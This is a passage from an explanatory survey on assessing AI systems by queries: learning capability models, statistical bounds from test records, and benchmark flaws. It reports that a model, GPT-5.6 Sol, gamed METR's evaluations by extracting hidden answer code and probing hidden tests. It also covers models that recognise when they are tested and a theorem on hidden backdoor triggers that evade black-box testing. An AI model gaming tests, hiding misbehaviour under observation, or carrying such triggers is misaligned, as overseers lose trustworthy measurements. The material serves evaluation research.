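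A description can be correct only if the system's behaviour fits its form as well as its vocabulary. Preconditions in these descriptions are lists of facts that must all hold. Suppose a robot works if it is either charged or plugged in. An assessor who removes the charge from a plugged-in robot will find that charge doesn't matter, and one who removes it from an unplugged robot will find that it does, so no single list is right. This restriction also makes the guarantees possible, because the assessor can test each fact separately. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* shows that for rule-like capabilities in general, black-box tests can't certify that a rule holds in every case, even when the system is a logical circuit of limited size. *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) reports soundness, completeness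 and convergence for a newer method intended for black-box systems such as foundation models. That method also uses a planning language of this kind, so the fit between language and system still matters.

### What correctness asks of each side

The assessor should report the number of runs behind each probability and how rare an outcome could be and still probably have appeared in that many runs. It is more honest to report "no drops in 50 attempts" than to leave dropping out of the description. The assessor should also test situations in which the capability ought to fail, and vary quantities outside the user's vocabulary to see whether they matter. If one does, the vocabulary needs a predicate for it, even if the user never asked for one.

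An assessor can't vary a quantity they don't know about, such as the charge of a battery that only the developer knows the robot has. Correctness therefore requires the developer to provide a full list of the robot's capabilities and of the quantities that the assessor can vary, in addition to the simulator access that interpretability already requires. The developer also has to announce updates that change the robot's behaviour. These requirements go beyond letting an assessor send instructions and watch the robot.

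## How an assessor finds an accurate description by asking

An assessor could try to write a description from records of what the system has already done. This is called passive learning, and it requires little from the developer beyond the records. One common rule, included in Srivastava and Verma's tutorial, collects every situation in which an action worked and treats whatever was true in all of them as the action's precondition. If every package in the records was brown, the rule makes being brown a precondition for unloading, which is the same mistake as with the delivery robot's blue crates.

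OLAM, another method in the tutorial, makes the system act and learns from both successes and failures. In the tutorial's example, a robot moves between rooms. When a move works, OLAM deletes from its list of possible conditions every one that was false at the time. When a move fails, OLAM can confirm a condition, such as that the two rooms must be connected, but only if every other condition on the list was satisfied. If the robot was in the wrong room and the rooms were also unconnected, either could have caused the failure.

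An assessor can avoid both problems by intervening to choose the situations, which is called active learning. There are far too many situations to try them all, so the assessor still has to decide which ones to try.

### The door example

The tutorial illustrates the size of the problem with a game in which a player can open a door. The vocabulary has four predicates: the player has the key, the door is open, the door is next to a given location, and the player is at that location. For each predicate, the precondition can require it to be true, require it to be false or leave it out. The effects can make it true, make it false or leave it unchanged. That makes eight choices with three options each, so there are 3⁸, or 6,561, candidate descriptions of this one capability, even if its results never vary by chance.

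In *Asking the Right Questions*, Verma and colleagues allow seven combinations per predicate instead of nine, because making a fact true is redundant when the capability already requires it to be true, and the same goes for false. That would leave 7⁴, or 2,401, candidates for the door. The number still grows very quickly. Two actions and five facts give 7¹⁰, or about 282 million.

The assessor can settle one place at a time. For the key's place in the precondition, there are three candidates: the key is required, it is forbidden, or it doesn't matter. The assessor looks for a query whose result would differ between two of them, which Verma and colleagues call a distinguishing query. For example, the player stands beside the closed door with the key, and the instruction is to open it. This should work if the key is required and fail if it is forbidden. The door opens, so the assessor discards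 "forbidden".

The assessor then repeats the query without the key. The door should now stay shut if the key is required, and open as before if it doesn't matter. The door stays shut, so the assessor discards "doesn't matter" and concludes that the key is required.

A successful query of this kind removes at least one candidate whatever the system does, because two contradictory predictions can't both be right. One of the three candidates must be correct, so two successful queries are enough to identify it for each place, and about 16 are enough for the door.

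### Why so few queries are enough

Sixteen queries can deal with 6,561 candidates because the assessor starts with abstract candidates, which fill in some places and leave the rest blank. "The key is forbidden", with the other seven places blank, stands for 3⁷, or 2,187, complete descriptions, which are its refinements. The player has just opened the door with the key in hand, so all of them are wrong, and the assessor can reject them together without considering each one.

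The first successful query therefore leaves 4,374 candidates and the second leaves 2,187. The next two settle another place and leave 729. Each settled place divides the number of candidates by three until one description remains. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of places, while the number of successful queries grows linearly. The example with 282 million candidates has 20 places and needs about 40 successful queries.

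A blank place means that the assessor doesn't know the entry yet, not that the predicate is irrelevant. If the assessor confused the two, an incorrect abstract candidate could make a prediction that happened to match the system's behaviour. The algorithm prevents this with a temporary extra condition, which stops it from relying on actions whose entries for the predicate are still blank. An assessor that starts with an empty description therefore has to settle a precondition first, because until then no query can distinguish between candidate effects.

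### How the assessor finds a query

A person can easily think of a query about the key, but thinking of one is harder when the useful situation is several steps away. Suppose the assessor wants to know whether opening the door makes "the door is open" true, and the available starting state has the key at the other end of the room. The two candidate descriptions make the same predictions until the player has fetched the key, walked to the door and tried to open it.

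Verma and colleagues hand this search to a planner, an ordinary program that finds a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Their contribution was to turn "find a query on which these two candidates disagree" into a problem that such a program can solve:

- The planner keeps two copies of the world, one for each candidate.
- It may use an action if the precondition holds according to at least one candidate.
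- If the precondition holds according to only one of them, the candidates disagree about whether the action is possible, and the planner has reached its goal.
- If it holds according to both, the planner applies each candidate's effects to that candidate's copy. It has reached its goal if the two copies now differ.

The plan the planner finds becomes the instructions in the query. Verma and colleagues prove that this planning problem has a solution exactly when a distinguishing query exists. The plan always ends with the action under examination, because the candidates agree about everything else. If no query can distinguish two candidates, they predict the same behaviour, and the algorithm keeps both.

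Some useful queries are unlikely to occur to a user. One example in the paper is to tell a delivery robot to load the same package into the same truck twice. The robot completes one step, stops, and reports that the truck is where it was and the package is in it. The second attempt fails because the package is no longer at the location, so loading must have removed it from there.

### When the system cannot carry out the query

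Suppose the assessor has worked out that a truck must be at a location before the robot can load a package into it, but has not yet considered where the package is. To test whether loading puts the package in the truck, the assessor sets up a state with the truck in place, without specifying the package's location, and tells the robot to load the package. The robot can't, because the package is somewhere else. Both candidate descriptions predicted that loading would be possible and differed only about its result, so the failure gives no reason to discard either.

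After a failed query, the algorithm searches a stock of states for one that includes everything in the failed state and in which the robot can perform the action. Any predicate that is false in this working state can't be a required condition. The algorithm then takes the facts that the working state has and the failed state lacks, and adds them one at a time to see how each one affects the action. Each failed query therefore settles at least one place.

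This is also why the missing key was informative in the door example. The player had just opened the door from an otherwise identical state, so only the missing key could explain the failure. Without a known working state, the assessor couldn't have ruled out a jammed lock.

The first working state can be hard to find. In the 2023 paper, Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the search is exponential in the worst case. To shorten the search, their later method uses capabilities that are already understood to move the system into new situations, and tries the others there. A capability that works only under a rare combination of conditions would still take a long time to assess, and a dangerous capability could well be of this kind.

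### The agent interrogation algorithm against FAMA

Verma and colleagues call the 2021 method the agent interrogation algorithm. They tested it on ten standard problems from the International Planning Competition, an event at which researchers compare planning programs. In each test, the system followed a model that the algorithm could not see. The researchers ran the algorithm ten times on each problem and found that the number of queries increased with the size of the vocabulary and the number of actions:

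| Planning problem | Predicates | Actions | Places to settle | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 5 | 3 | 30 | 17 |
| Blocksworld | 9 | 4 | 72 | 48 |
| Logistics | 18 | 6 | 216 | 68 |
| Rovers | 82 | 9 | 1,476 | 370 |
| Freecell | 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 535 |

In this table, each way of applying a predicate to an action's arguments counts as a separate predicate, so "the truck is at the location" and "the package is at the location" are two predicates. The number of places is twice the number of predicates times the number of actions. In all ten problems, the algorithm used less than one query per place, well below two per place, partly because it stores each answer and reuses it when the same query comes up again. The average time per query was between 5 and 25 milliseconds in nine of the problems and 2.24 seconds in Freecell.

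Verma and colleagues compared the interrogation algorithm with FAMA, a passive learner from 2019. They measured accuracy as the share of places that a program had filled in correctly, and gave FAMA more and more recordings until it ran out of memory. FAMA sometimes got close to the correct model sooner, but its accuracy kept rising and falling because some new recordings led it to add false conditions. A user who did not already know the correct model could not have told when to stop. The interrogation algorithm converged on the correct model and took less time per query. FAMA also failed outright on several problems. It ran out of memory on Freecell and Barman, constructed a faulty planning problem for Logistics, and could not learn Termes because it assumes that no action requires a fact to be false.

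The comparison does not isolate the benefit of choosing the queries, because the two programs differed both in their data and in how they analysed it. FAMA's recordings were random sequences of three actions, the length of the longest plan in the other algorithm's queries. The researchers could have separated the two effects by also testing FAMA on the recordings from those queries.

In a further test, the systems reported their states as pictures. The researchers wrote an image classifier for each predicate, and the algorithm learned the correct model of two small games, Sokoban and Doors. Sokoban took 201 queries on average for 210 places. Doors took 252 for only 40 places, or more than six per place. The figure of two per place therefore counts only successful queries, and the total can be much higher when many attempts don't settle anything. Someone who pays for an assessment by the query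 should budget for the higher total.

### When results vary by chance

A fixed list of instructions works badly with the café robot, because the right next step depends on whether it managed to pick up the can. QACE, the method in the 2023 paper, instead uses policies, which give an instruction for each situation that may arise, as in the earlier dishwasher query. It finds them with a planner that handles actions with several possible outcomes. The planner searches for a policy that is certain to reach a point where the two candidates disagree.

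QACE first identifies which conditions each capability needs and which outcomes are possible, leaving out probabilities. It then counts how often each outcome occurred in the recorded runs. If probabilities had been included from the start, the assessor could not have eliminated candidates one place at a time, because probabilities can take infinitely many values.

Verma and colleagues tested QACE on five simulated systems. They compared it with another method, GLIB, on all but the café robot, whose planning software was incompatible with GLIB. GLIB explores by picking a goal it has not tried before, using its current description to plan how to reach it, carrying out the plan and correcting the description. One version, GLIB-G, sets goals about particular objects, and the other, GLIB-L, sets general goals.

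Every method learned from a single problem with at most seven objects. The researchers then tested the descriptions on problems with twice as many objects, using 3,500 random transitions. They ran each method 30 times on each system, with a limit of four hours.

| System | Predicates | Capabilities | Faster method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | 8 | 4 | GLIB, by a small margin |
| Driver | 4 | 2 | QACE |
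| First responder robot | 13 | 10 | QACE |
| Elevator controller | 12 | 10 | QACE |

QACE needed at most 4 per cent as many samples as GLIB-G to reach the error at which GLIB-G stopped improving. On the more complex systems, GLIB-L spent so long choosing goals that it ran out of time after a few samples. GLIB-G could take many steps but often got stuck because, once it had learned something false, it tended to repeat a plan that never exposed the mistake. QACE is less prone to this because it builds every query around a question that is still open. Its final descriptions had an error of approximately zero on all five systems, as measured by the exact version of the variational distance.

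The one exception, GLIB's small lead on the warehouse robot, remains unexplained. Verma and colleagues attribute it to the robot having "just two capabilities", one of which always has the same result, but their appendix lists four: stacking, unstacking, picking up and placing. The system with two capabilities is the driver. One of them, changing a tyre, always works, but QACE was faster on that system. Either the explanation or a label must be wrong. The results for the two largest systems matter more for an assessor, since any method can easily explore a short list of capabilities.

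### What the experiments can measure

The researchers could grade the descriptions in both sets of experiments because they had built the test systems and knew the true models. Most of the systems came from planning competitions and used the same kind of language as the descriptions, so an exact description was sure to exist. The experiments show that the algorithms find an exact description efficiently when one exists.

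An assessor with an unfamiliar robot has no true model to compare the description with. They can reserve some runs and check whether the description predicts them, but this only exposes errors in the kinds of situation those runs include. The 2021 paper also suggests using the number of settled places as a running estimate of accuracy. However, every place can be settled even when the vocabulary lacks a concept that matters, as with the café robot's charge. It would be safer to report the number as a measure of progress and give the error on the reserved runs separately.

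### Language models as interrogators

The interrogation algorithm needs a vocabulary and a list of places to begin. A language model can suggest a hypothesis or an experiment without either, so it could be useful for systems that nobody has described in this way.

Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, tested how well language models work out the rule inside a black box. The black boxes were short programs that turn a list of integers into a single integer, 46 artificial languages (such as strings of As followed by the same number of Bs), and an economic equation that determines which of two baskets of goods has the higher utility. The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the passive condition, it received between 2 and 100 random examples. In the active condition, it started with 10 examples and could then try its own inputs for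 up to 50 rounds.

With random examples, GPT-4o stopped improving after about 10. Bayesian inference, a statistical method that weighs each hypothesis in a defined set by how well it fits the evidence, kept improving up to 100. When GPT-4o could choose its inputs, it did better on all three kinds of box but still fell short of Bayesian inference. In one case, the hidden rule required some number of As, then the same number of Bs, then twice as many Cs. GPT-4o at first had the order of the letters right but not their proportions. It then tried ABCCCC, which the box rejected, and AABBCCCC, which the box accepted, and arrived at the rule.

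Having GPT-4o analyse the evidence before it chose more inputs also raised its score, by about 17 per cent on the programs and 44 per cent on the languages, compared with choosing inputs without analysis. The researchers examined 20 failures from the passive condition for each kind of box. GPT-4o had produced needlessly complicated rules in 17 of the failures on programs, and had failed to use evidence it already had in 16 of the failures on equations.

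When the researchers gave GPT-4o the inputs and answers from one run as ready-made observations, it did worse than when it had chosen the inputs itself. Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, gained little from GPT-4o's inputs compared with random examples, although it did gain from choosing its own. This is the most important result for third-party assessment because a second assessor who uses a language model may be unable to reach the first one's conclusion from the same transcript. With the interrogation algorithm, however, anyone who has the queries and answers can check which candidates those answers rule out.

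GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so its scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The boxes were also free of noise and always gave the same answer to the same input, which makes them easier to describe than a café robot. The experiment design is still useful, and an assessor could use it to test a newer model before relying on it.

In *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes*, Shindo, Deng and colleagues (2026) give the language model a more limited role. Their method builds a symbolic model of a computer game, made up of predicates, rules for choosing actions and predictions of what each action will do. The language model proposes changes to this symbolic model but doesn't decide whether to keep them. After each round of play, the method generates questions and tests aimed at earlier mistakes. A test restores a saved moment in the game, runs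 a short series of actions in both the real game and the symbolic model, and compares the results. The method normally accepts a change only if it improves the game score, the answers or the predictions without making any of the others much worse.

The researchers tested the method on three Atari-style games, using about 150 of these restored moments per game. The table compares the method's predictions for those moments with those of a decision tree, a simple learning method that used the same data. The table also gives the method's score on a separate set of questions about each game, where each answer needed supporting evidence from the symbolic model.

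| Game | Predictions, symbolic model | Predictions, decision tree | Questions, symbolic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| Seaquest | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| King Kong | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

The symbolic model predicted far better than the decision tree, but in King Kong it scored 0.86 on the questions and only 0.38 on the predictions. The two measures are not directly comparable, since some questions only ask what an object is or where it is. Still, someone who judged the symbolic model by its answers would have greatly overestimated how well it predicts what happens next. An assessor should therefore test a description by its predictions, even when it answers questions well.

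Shindo and colleagues built the player they were modelling, so theirs was not a third-party assessment. They also did not test each part of the method separately, so it is unclear how much the questions contributed beyond the tests. An outside assessor could still divide the work in the same way, asking a language model for missing predicates and unusual situations to try, then using runs of the real system to decide which suggestions to keep.

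## Correctness when the system is a general-purpose model

Someone assessing a language model, or an agent that uses one, has no agreed vocabulary, no finite set of candidate descriptions and no true model to check the result against.

A language model accepts any text, and no list of predicates covers everything that might matter in a conversation. Without an agreed vocabulary, the assessor can't list the candidates, so a single answer can't rule out thousands of them at once, as the key did in the door example. If a model gives safe advice about one medicine, the assessor learns little about what it will say about another. The developer also has no specification of the model's behaviour that could answer that question.

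As with the contract summaries, a person or another model often has to judge the outputs. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) advise against using a judge from the same family as the model under test, because the judge may prefer outputs like its own. They also want the report to specify what the assessor tested, including the model's version, settings and tools, and how much computation it could use.

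The assessor cannot establish soundness or completeness under these conditions, but can still make the narrower claim that the system fails less often than a stated rate under stated conditions.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose an assessor runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If each trial has a probability p of failing, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5 per cent:

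(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the assessor can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, the assessor needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. The 95 per cent describes the reliability of the method. If the true rate were above the claimed limit, the assessor would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures.

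A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so one failure in 30,000 trials supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 6,300. If the developer fixes the fault, the fixed model is a different system and the count should start again. An assessor who leaves out the failed trial and keeps the other 29,999 no longer has a valid limit.

Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. A model that holds a million conversations a day would fail in about a hundred of them. The trials can also take a lot of time. If people have to judge the results, 30,000 answers at five minutes each take 2,500 hours.

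*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a protocol that would move most of this work to the developer. The developer runs the many evaluations behind a statistical claim, and the auditor checks a much smaller number. That number grows roughly with the square root of the developer's, so when the developer runs a hundred times more evaluations, the auditor checks only about ten times more. But the claim is about an average over inputs from a particular generator, so it applies to real users only if their inputs are similar.

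### How the assumptions fail

The bound assumes that trials are independent. An assessor might write 300 scenarios and have a program reword each one a hundred times. If the wording never affects whether the model fails, those 30,000 trials provide no more evidence than the original 300, and the bound is 1 per cent instead of 0.01 per cent. Running the same prompt repeatedly has a similar problem, because it samples the randomness in the model's answers but not the variety in its inputs.

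The trials also have to reflect how people use the system. An assessor who tests a medical chatbot on well-spelled English questions has no bound on its error rate for patients who write in fragments or in another language. Records of real conversations would help, but usually only the developer has them.

The judge has to notice failures. If a judge catches half of them at random, the assessor needs twice as many clean trials to support the same claim. If the judge always misses a certain kind, such as a plausible but invented court case, no number of trials can rule out failures of that kind.

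Finally, as with the café robot, the result holds only until the system changes. For a language model, even different tools or new standing instructions can change the failure rate.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's test suite has more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

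METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the hidden tests.

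| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates use the same runs. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, although it may not have tried. Counting it as success treats skill at finding bugs in a test environment as the ability to finish weeks of software work. Discarding the cheating runs avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

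The standard interval of 5 to 40 hours doesn't contain either of the other estimates. It accounts for the limited number of tasks under one scoring rule, but not for the possibility that the rule is wrong, or for any cheating that METR failed to detect, which would count as success under every rule.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That may well be right, but the conclusion relies little on METR's own measurement and partly on evidence from the developer. The loopholes in the tasks were a flaw in the test, but the model's use of them is also a finding about the model. An assessor can close the known loopholes, but should also report how often the model looked for them.

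### Flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the code from before it was fixed, and has to write its own fix. A program then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. This looks like an ideal way to check correctness, since it is automatic and gives the same result every time. Three experts had also reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

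OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the problems, which an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found material flaws in 59.4 per cent:

- 35.5 per cent had tests that were too narrow and rejected correct repairs over details of implementation. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentions.
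- 18.8 per cent had tests that were too wide and checked for things nobody had asked for. In one case, the description covered one fault and the tests covered three.
- 5.1 per cent had other problems.

These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, and those are more likely to have bad tests. About 82 of the chosen problems were flawed, which is 16 per cent of the full 500. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so flawed problems may have accounted for most of the remaining room for improvement.

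The audit also found an error in the other direction. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had information about the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of the original problems or fixes. Google's model reproduced one fix in detail, including exact line numbers, from the problem's ID alone.

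Narrow tests lower a model's score, while prior exposure raises it. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, and they interact because a model that has seen the original repair is more likely to use the function name that a narrow test requires. Some of the highest scores may therefore reflect memorisation. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement benchmark. The leading score on its public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark too.

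### When prior exposure matters

Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, studies whether a test is still useful when the model may have been trained on its questions. In his setup, a learner builds a model and an evaluator has to estimate how well it works. Both have the same test questions, and the learner can train the model in any way. Talwar proves that the evaluator can get an accurate estimate from the model's answers to those questions if, and essentially only if, a small number of distinct inputs make up almost all of the model's use.

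His example is a chatbot for a transit agency. Many users will ask what a monthly pass costs. If the model has memorised the right answer, it will give it to all of them, so memorisation does no harm. Evelyn can record the model's answers to one sample of questions, draw a second sample, and assume the worst score for any question in the second that wasn't in the first. If users keep asking the same things, few questions get the worst score and the estimate is accurate.

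If nearly every input is new, the estimate can be worthless, because Lauren's model could store the answers to all the test questions and fail on everything else. Programming problems are new more often than questions about bus passes are.

Fresh questions restore the usual statistical bounds, including 3/n. Talwar also shows that for some kinds of task, Evelyn can use fresh, unlabelled inputs by asking related questions whose answers must be consistent. He compares this to shuffling the options in a multiple-choice test, where a model that knows the answer should still pick it after it moves from B to D. An earlier study found that shuffling lowered models' scores significantly.

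### Models that recognise a test

Even a fresh test with a perfect judge can mislead if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied this detection in six open-weight models, using three answers to each of 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark. GPT-5.4 checked the answers for signs that the model giving them thought it was being evaluated. It found such signs in between 0.17 and 6.1 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

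For one model, Olmo3-32B, they repeated the measurement after successive stages of training:

| Stage | Any sign of awareness | Explicit awareness or adaptation to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.9% | 0.53% |
| After training on example answers | 3.37% | 0.07% |
| After training on preferences | 3.83% | 0.13% |
| After training to reason | 6.1% | 0.13% |

The share of answers with any sign rose almost sevenfold, but all of the increase came from signs that the judge rated "weak or ambiguous". Explicit signs fell from about 16 answers in 3,000 to about 4. The results support the claim that training changes how often a model's answers hint at being tested, but they don't show that training made this model more likely to adapt its behaviour.

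A model's written output may also reveal little about what it represents internally. Heidari and colleagues built a detector that reads a model's internal activations, and found that it could distinguish benchmark questions from real users' conversations with better than chance accuracy in all six models. Its readings barely correlated with signs of test recognition in the models' text. The detector may partly respond to style, since a school mathematics problem doesn't look much like a casual chat. Still, an assessor shouldn't conclude that a model failed to distinguish a test from real use just because its output doesn't mention being tested.

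Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing the model's tendency to mention being tested made it more likely, in some cases, to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that saying they are being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do. Both findings can be true, because the effect may depend on the model and on what it stands to gain.

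Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly easy to see, and METR might worry more if later models showed much less of this, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. A lack of observed misbehaviour is reassuring only if the assessor has some reason to think the model would have behaved the same way unobserved.

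### The argument from hidden triggers

Vishal Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, turns this worry into a theorem. He works at Johns Hopkins University and is not the Siddharth Srivastava who worked with Verma. His preprint concerns a model with a hidden switch and relies on four premises:

- the switch is on for at most a small share ε of test inputs;
- it is on for at least a larger share δ of inputs in use;
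- when it is off, the model behaves exactly like a safe one;
- the assessor sees only outputs and has no inputs from actual use.

Suppose the switch is on for 1 in 10,000 test inputs and half of all inputs in use, and that the model always fails when the switch is on and never when it is off. If an assessor draws 1,000 test inputs at random, there is a 90 per cent chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them turns on the switch. The results are then the same as those of a model that never fails, so the assessor has to give both models the same estimate. Their true failure rates in use are 50 and 0 per cent, so any single estimate is off by at least 25 percentage points for one of them.

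With m tests, and with L for the difference between the failure rates when the switch is on and off, Srivastava proves that the expected error for at least one of the two models is no less than

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ.

In the example, this is about 11 percentage points. The formula is conservative, but it still shows that a large test of the wrong inputs can leave a large risk undetected.

The 3/n bound comes from the same arithmetic. Srivastava calculates that an assessor needs 2,996 random queries for a 95 per cent chance of finding a trigger that affects 1 in 1,000 test inputs. After 30,000 clean trials, an assessor can say that ε is probably below 1 in 10,000, but has learned nothing about δ, which is what users care about.

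The theorem is much weaker against an assessor who chooses the inputs. Srivastava's bound for that case is (εL/4) × (1 − mε), which in the same example is about 0.002 percentage points. To defeat every strategy for choosing inputs, he scatters the triggers at random over all inputs, so, as he acknowledges, they are expected to be as rare in use as in testing. His proof therefore does not rule out that a skilled assessor could find a trigger that is rare in tests and common in use.

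He gives the example of a self-driving car that might be tested with hardly any snow and then belong to someone who lives where it always snows. An assessor can avoid this danger by testing the car in snow.

Srivastava adds cryptography to obtain the large gap against an assessor who chooses the inputs. Every input the model receives in use contains a secret code that turns on the switch, and no one without the key can feasibly produce such a code. The assessor can then query the model for as long as they like and learn practically nothing. But somebody has to build this mechanism and add a valid code to every user's input. The result also depends on the assessor having no inputs from use. An assessor who replayed a single recorded input would see the model fail.

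The assumption that the model behaves perfectly when the switch is off is also a strong one. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it believes nobody is testing it, and mistakes 5 per cent of tests for real use. About 60 random tests would then give a 95 per cent chance of seeing the misbehaviour, provided the judge can recognise it. Srivastava extends his results to triggers with only partly visible effects, but the extended formula for an assessor who chooses inputs is wrong, because it gives zero in the case where it should match the original bound. The main result for random testing doesn't depend on this extension.

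Srivastava states that his theorems concern worst cases and don't imply that ordinary trained models have such switches. They show that a clean record of outputs can't rule out a switch without some further assumption. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the results of a finite set of behavioural tests can fit several hypotheses about a model that responds to signs of evaluation. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) names two remedies: the evaluator can draw finer distinctions, or add a source of information that the system doesn't control. The café assessor needed finer distinctions when the vocabulary had no word for charge. Records of real use would be one source outside the system's control, and access to the model's internals might be another.

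### Testing the assessor

An assessor who has no true model to compare with can still create part of one by planting faults, then check whether the assessment finds them. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes a design of this kind, in which the auditor is a language model, GPT-6 Astra. It can send inputs to a clinical prediction model and read the predictions, but has no access to the model's weights or files. For some of the models, the researchers add a flaw inside the tool that returns the predictions. They made sure beforehand that flawed and clean models return output in the same form for every call, so that the auditor can't identify a flawed one from an error message.

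They also logged every call the auditor made, used a program to flag calls that tried to look inside the tool instead of querying the model, and read the flagged calls one by one. This is a sensible precaution after METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol, because an automated assessor can also cheat.

The 3/n rule also applies to planted faults. If an assessor finds all of 20 planted faults, the rate at which they miss faults of that kind could still be as high as about 14 per cent (3/n gives 15, but 14 is closer to the exact limit for so few trials). This limit applies only to the kinds of fault that were planted, and people can only plant faults they have thought of.

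## What generalisability requires

Verma's third criterion, in *Data-Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, is that the assessment method "works well for different types of AI systems". An assessor who can describe a café robot should be able to use the same method on a warehouse robot, or on another company's café robot with quite different software.

People who write about testing also use the word in three other ways, and a method can meet Verma's criterion without delivering any of them:

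- A description can hold in larger or new environments. QACE's descriptions did so when the researchers doubled the number of objects, because a rule about "an item" applies to any number of items.
- An assessment can stay valid as the system changes.
- A test result can hold in deployment, when real users work with the system.

### Why a method based on queries carries over

An assessor who analysed source code would need a new method for every kind of code. Queries deal only with what the system does, so if the maker of the café robot replaces its planning program with a neural network, the assessor can use the same queries on the new version and interpret the results in the same way.

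Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, make this argument for AI audits in general. They compare query access to crash-testing a car. If developers change a model's architecture, the auditor can reuse the same test as long as the types of input and output stay the same. An auditor could use one test on every hiring tool that takes an application and returns a score. Cen and Alur acknowledge that the auditor cannot learn from such a test what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

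The condition about inputs and outputs matters a great deal in robotics, because a test for a hiring tool is useless for a café robot, and even a test for a café robot is not much use for a lawnmower. For each new kind of system, the assessor again needs the inputs that Srivastava and Verma list, including a vocabulary with its rules, a simulator and usually a list of capabilities. Only the algorithm that chooses queries and eliminates candidates can be reused unchanged. Query counts don't include the work of preparing these inputs, which could easily take longer than the queries.

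The group has also widened the range of behaviour it can handle. In 2021, *Data Efficient Algorithms and Interpretability Requirements for Personalized Assessment* claimed results for systems that don't change, in settings where nothing is hidden and the same action always has the same result. By 2023, Verma's *Sample Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Taskable AI Systems* kept only the condition that nothing is hidden. But the group used several algorithms to do this, each of which drops only some of the assumptions. QACE handles chance but assumes that the robot stays the same, while the group's method for changing systems assumes that nothing happens by chance. Neither covers a café robot that sometimes drops things and also learns on the job.

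### A vocabulary written by a language model

For an agent that uses a language model, writing the vocabulary by hand may be the hardest part of the preparation. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write it. They studied HackingBuddyGPT, an agent for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer, with permission, to find its weaknesses. The agent ran on the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash and made 20 attempts at each of 12 deliberately vulnerable machines, with at most 20 turns per attempt.

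The method turns the records of these attempts into a diagram for each machine:

1. A language model reads the records and proposes categories for the agent's actions and the machine's responses.
2. It merges categories that mean the same thing.
3. It labels every step of every attempt with one action category and one response category.
4. A learning algorithm called Alergia arranges the labelled attempts in a tree and merges points after which the attempts continue in similar ways.

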